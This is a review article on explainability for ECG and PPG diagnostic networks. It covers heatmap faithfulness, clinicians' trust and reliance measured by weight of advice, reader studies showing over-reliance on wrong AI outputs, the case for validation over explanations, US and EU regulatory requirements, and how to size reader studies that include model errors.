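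Another check used the Taiwanese patients, whose records included the cause of each cardiac arrest. If the network merely detected severe illness, it should predict all arrests about equally well. Its AUROC was 0.767 for arrests caused by a disturbed heart rhythm but only 0.582 for those with causes such as lung or brain disease.

This evidence better supports the claim that the marker predicts risk than the claim that the network relies on it. The generated heartbeats changed in several ways at once, so the slurred wave may not have caused the rise in predicted risk. Networks given only one lead did almost as well as the full network, which suggests that the predictive information is not confined to aVL. Slurring the end of the R wave in a real ECG, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the network relies on the slur.

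Obermeyer and colleagues propose fibrosis as a mechanism, in which scar tissue spreads between the muscle cells. Scattered scars would repeatedly split the electrical wave as it crosses the heart, which could blur the end of the QRS complex and make dangerous rhythms more likely. Among the few patients who had a heart MRI, reviewers who did not know the predictions found subtle, widespread signs of scarring more often in the high-risk group. The researchers call these findings speculative because patients sent for an MRI are not typical and MRI often misses mild fibrosis. They suggest comparing ECGs with samples of heart tissue.

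## Using explanations in medical decisions

A doctor who sees a heatmap beside an ECG in an emergency department has a few minutes to decide what to do for one patient and cannot retrain the network, whereas researchers can spend years testing a claimed discovery. The heatmap may not help the doctor decide even if it accurately shows which parts of the signal the network used, and it may lead to harm if it is misleading.

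Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, argue that evaluations should cover how well the model performs, how faithful its explanations are, and how those explanations affect clinical decisions. They say the effect on decisions remains largely unexplored for ECGs. Most of the evidence from clinicians concerns their opinions of heatmaps.

### What clinicians think of ECG heatmaps

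Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The clinicians first judged from the plain ECG how likely it was that a blocked coronary artery was causing a heart attack. They then saw a heatmap from a network trained to detect such blockages. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the heatmaps an average of 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.96 for clinical relevance, and their confidence in the network's predictions an average of 1.71.

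The clinicians rated their confidence in the network about a point higher than the helpfulness of the heatmaps, so their confidence probably did not come mainly from the heatmaps. The network was about as accurate as the clinicians (AUROC 0.872 compared with 0.855), and they may have trusted it because it often agreed with them. No group saw the predictions without heatmaps, so the ratings cannot show whether the heatmaps raised confidence. The study also could not test whether the heatmaps affected the clinicians' accuracy, because they made their diagnoses before seeing them.

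The clinicians noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think the network's convolutional layers, which span all 12 leads, contributed to this mismatch. Some of the emphasis may have been justified, because a blocked right coronary artery often lowers the ST segment in these two leads.

Beck and John asked five clinicians to choose between a heatmap and a counterfactual, and all five preferred the heatmap. The counterfactual display had three traces to compare: the patient's ECG, a version altered to look normal to the network, and an average example of the predicted arrhythmia. The heatmap had only one trace, so the clinicians may have preferred it only because it was quicker to read.

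Their preference also doesn't show whether the network is right. Its accuracy was 98.3% on one dataset but 73.5% when Beck and John added a second. On the combined data, only 23% of the atrial premature beats it reported were real, and a heatmap can look just as clear for the false detections.

### Preference, trust, reliance and accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, which is an attitude towards a model, from reliance, which is how much the model influences what a person does. They measure reliance by how far someone's estimate moves towards the model's:

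weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor puts the risk of infarction at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 80% and raises the estimate to 50%, the doctor has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points toward the model. The weight of advice is therefore 30/60, or 0.5, whether or not the patient is having an infarction. Greater reliance improves accuracy only if people rely on the model when it is better than they are, which Nicolson and colleagues call appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means following the model when it is worse, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is better.

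No ECG or PPG study appears to have measured all of these together, so the ultrasound study is the closest substitute. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from 65 images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of training images.

| Measure | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
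|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | Not applicable | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | Not applicable | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | Not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Adding explanations significantly changed only the clinicians' confidence. If the study had measured only confidence, the explanations would have seemed successful. The small fall in error may be due to chance, or to practice, since every clinician saw the explanations last. The model's error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

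The averages also hid differences between clinicians, some of whom did worse with explanations than without them. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that a heatmap will help either its most or its least experienced staff.

Attribution heatmaps seem especially likely to improve clinicians' opinions of an AI without improving their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps were more often linked to better perceptions of the AI, while their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, however, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were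 associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures.

### Reading signals with and without explanations

The most direct ECG evidence comes from a small experiment by Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (*Tell Me or Show Me?*, 2025), who asked 23 hospital physicians to diagnose nine ECGs each. Three ECGs were plain, three had the segments relevant to the diagnosis marked in colour, and three came with a written diagnosis.

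| Display | Diagnostic accuracy | Viewing time spent on the relevant segments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ECG | 56% | 31% |
| Marked segments | 66% | 50% |
| Written diagnosis | 80% | 32% |

The ten-point gain from marking was not statistically significant, but with only three ECGs per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The marks clearly drew the physicians' eyes, yet those who looked longer at the relevant segments were no more accurate. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments. They also felt less autonomous than with a plain ECG.

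The researchers prepared the marks themselves, and every mark and written diagnosis was correct. The experiment therefore tested the equivalent of perfectly plausible heatmaps from a model that is never wrong. Real heatmaps would probably help less. Because there were no errors, the experiment also could not measure over-reliance.

Studies of complete AI systems usually can't isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six physicians read 403 ECGs for signs of heart muscle disease. Their accuracy averaged 64.6% without AI assistance and rose with it, while the network alone reached 82.9%. The study compared assisted readings with unassisted ones, so the network's prediction alone could account for the whole gain.

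*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with and without explanations. Eight sleep professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. When they used the AI to review their own finished work, they performed about 30% better at detecting individual awakenings with explanations than without. The explained version took more time, but seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

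However, the explained version displayed confidence scores as well as attributions, so the heatmaps may not have caused the benefit. A reviewer can use a confidence score alone to decide which events to check again. The professionals' improvement over unaided scoring was also measured against a reference from the same clinical standard used to train the AI, so anyone who agreed with the AI more often would tend to do better.

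*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) is a registered randomised trial in which physicians and medical students reading ECGs see either a network's predicted probability of infarction or that probability with a Grad-CAM heatmap. The planned enrolment was about 130, and the registry entry lists no results. One primary outcome is how closely participants' estimates match the AI's. A closer match is an improvement only when the AI is right, so the results will need separate figures for right and wrong predictions. No published reader study appears to have tested heatmaps for PPG.

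### When the model is wrong

An explanation can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. The evidence for this is much stronger for photographs of skin than for ECGs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 images each, ten of which the AI classified correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each person's unaided answers.

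| Shown with the image | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same with a Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The same with a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heatmap hardly changed what people did with the prediction. The written explanation made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the net effect is

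4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

which is +2.9 points at the experiment's 10 out of 12, and zero when p is about 58%. If adding one error does three times as much harm as avoiding one does good, the second term becomes 19.5(1 − p), and the AI must be right more than 80% of the time. The same explanation could therefore help at one hospital and do harm at another where the model is less accurate.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The prediction without an explanation helped them most. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong AI output did not mislead the clinicians. But their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view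 also did worse when it was wrong. Experience seems to protect against this somewhat, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

A larger trial tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a biased model. MDedge reports that hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from real cases, which included chest X-rays. Of these clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

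That figure does not mean that the explanations caused the harm, because the same biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations in the trial (Jabbour et al., 2023). The explanations may have prevented about two points of the loss, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did not restore the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading written explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

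ECG heatmaps can also look normal when the network is wrong. Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia*, trained a network to separate the common form of atrial flutter from other fast atrial rhythms. The evidence for this distinction should lie in the atrial activity. One of their example heatmaps for misclassified patients gave significant weight to the QRS complex, which might have alerted a doctor. The others marked the atrial activity, as they should for a correct output.

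Disagreement with the doctors was a better warning of the network's errors. The network and the majority of the specialists agreed on 38 of the 57 test patients, and both were right every time. All eight of the network's errors were therefore among the 19 disagreements. With so few patients, the true error rate when they agree could still be about 8%. Checking for disagreement takes no extra work, however, and requires no heatmap.

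### Explanations or validation?

Supporters of explanations argue that a clinician has to judge one patient at a time. Knowing that a network is right for 90% of patients does not show which 10% it gets wrong. If a heatmap marks a loose electrode or a pacemaker spike, the clinician has a reason to reject that output.

Some reader studies support this view. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy using AI without explanations and 82.7% with them, a significant difference, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall record of accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

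Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take the opposing view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions, and that rigorous testing on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere is a more direct way to make a model safe. A heatmap shows only a location, so a clinician who sees a raised ST segment highlighted may wrongly assume that the network used the elevation. Ghassemi is also an author of the skin-image study, whose results for the public fit this concern.

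Validation can also show which patients a classifier is less reliable for. Shaulian and colleagues describe a European test in which a network that detects a weakly pumping heart performed less well in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. A warning about these conditions can help doctors know when to be careful, and researchers can check it by counting errors. The same review describes the EAGLE trial, in which giving primary care clinicians the output of such a network led to more new diagnoses within 90 days. It is still unknown whether patients lived longer or better as a result.

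Validation is hard to rely on because developers often don't do it. Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, estimate that fewer than 15% of published models for children's heart rhythms have been tested on independent data from several centres. Validation can also miss a fault that doesn't appear at the test hospitals, such as one caused by a new type of ECG machine. A heatmap might reveal such a fault, but only if it is faithful and someone recognises what is wrong.

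*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) found in interviews with 23 clinicians in England that they valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether explanations help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These studies cover many kinds of explanation, and none of the evidence above shows that a heatmap helps doctors reject a wrong ECG diagnosis. Validation should therefore come first, and a hospital should treat a heatmap as an addition whose benefit must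 be shown separately.

### What the law requires of explanations

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a recording device, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the ECG as an example of such a signal. A network that diagnoses disease from ECG or PPG waveforms therefore remains a medical device, even if a heatmap met the separate condition that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Its developer has to support its safety and effectiveness with other evidence, and the exemption does not require a regulated device to display a heatmap.

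The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Neither article prescribes heatmaps or sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A heatmap that made doctors accept more wrong outputs would undermine the oversight required by Article 14, even if it seemed to satisfy Article 13.

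These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

### Four uses and the checks they require

The checks an explanation needs depend on what happens if it is wrong. A misleading heatmap wastes a few hours of a developer's debugging time, but it might lead a doctor to send home a patient with a blocked artery.

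| Use | Required checks | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a network | Randomisation test on the same network; editing the suspected feature and running the network again | The map survives randomisation, or the edit does not change the output |
| Supporting a published or regulatory claim | Method and settings fixed in advance; retraining, randomisation and perturbation tests for each diagnosis; comparison with chance and with a copy of the signal; a random sample that includes errors | The map does no better than a control that ignores the network, or the claimed pattern disappears after retraining |
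| Discovering a new sign of disease | All the checks for a published claim; editing only the proposed sign; measuring it at another hospital with different machines; independent evidence for a mechanism | The output does not respond to the sign, or the sign predicts disease only where the equipment differs between sick and healthy patients |
| Display at the bedside | All the checks for a published claim; validation of the network at other hospitals; a randomised reader study with the intended users that includes wrong outputs | Users accept more wrong outputs with the heatmap than with the prediction alone, or their decisions do not improve |

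The best-supported use of explanations is debugging. In *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the errors of a network that classifies fast heart rhythms. The maps helped them trace some errors to wide QRS complexes from pacemakers, which the network misclassified as ventricular tachycardia, and others to noise that it apparently treated as extra P waves. Developers can test each suspected cause by removing the noise or the pacemaker beats. However, normal-looking maps don't show that a network has no faults.

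A few attractive examples are not enough to support a regulatory claim. Gumpfer and colleagues warn that a method can produce convincing maps for single patients and still systematically fail to mark the decisive part of the beat. A developer who tells a regulator that a network "uses the ST segment" should have to show that changing the ST segment changes the output.

Showing explanations at the bedside needs the most evidence, but it is already happening. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* describes a commercial product that adds shading behind the ECG trace and scores each lead by removing it and measuring the effect on the prediction. The company says the display is especially useful for triage nurses, emergency physicians and heart specialists, but this claim is not evidence that it improves decisions. Nurses and other users with less training in reading ECGs may also be the most easily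 swayed, as the public and the medical students were in the skin-image experiments.

The choice of explanation method can change what these users see. Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the black box*, applied Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad × SIGN to a network that detects infarction in emergency patients. The three methods marked different regions of the same ECG, although all the regions were clinically relevant. A doctor who saw only one map could not tell from it that the other methods marked different regions.

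A reader study for bedside use has to include many wrong outputs, or it cannot measure over-reliance. Suppose doctors reject 60% of wrong predictions when they see the prediction alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% with a heatmap. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

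readings of ECGs on which the network is wrong. If the network errs on 10% of patients and the researchers choose ECGs at random, each group has to make about 3,840 readings. If a third of the chosen ECGs are errors, about 1,150 are enough. Both numbers rise if the same doctors read many ECGs, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Doctors may also become more suspicious when the network is wrong a third of the time, so the researchers should report results for right and wrong outputs separately and weight them by how often each occurs in practice.

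The study should also test when to show the heatmap. Xu and colleagues found that wrong suggestions did more harm when people saw them first, and the sleep professionals performed best when they used the AI with explanations to check finished work. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest providing support only on request. Asking doctors to record their own reading before they see the software's prediction and heatmap would also preserve the disagreement that flagged every error in the atrial flutter study.
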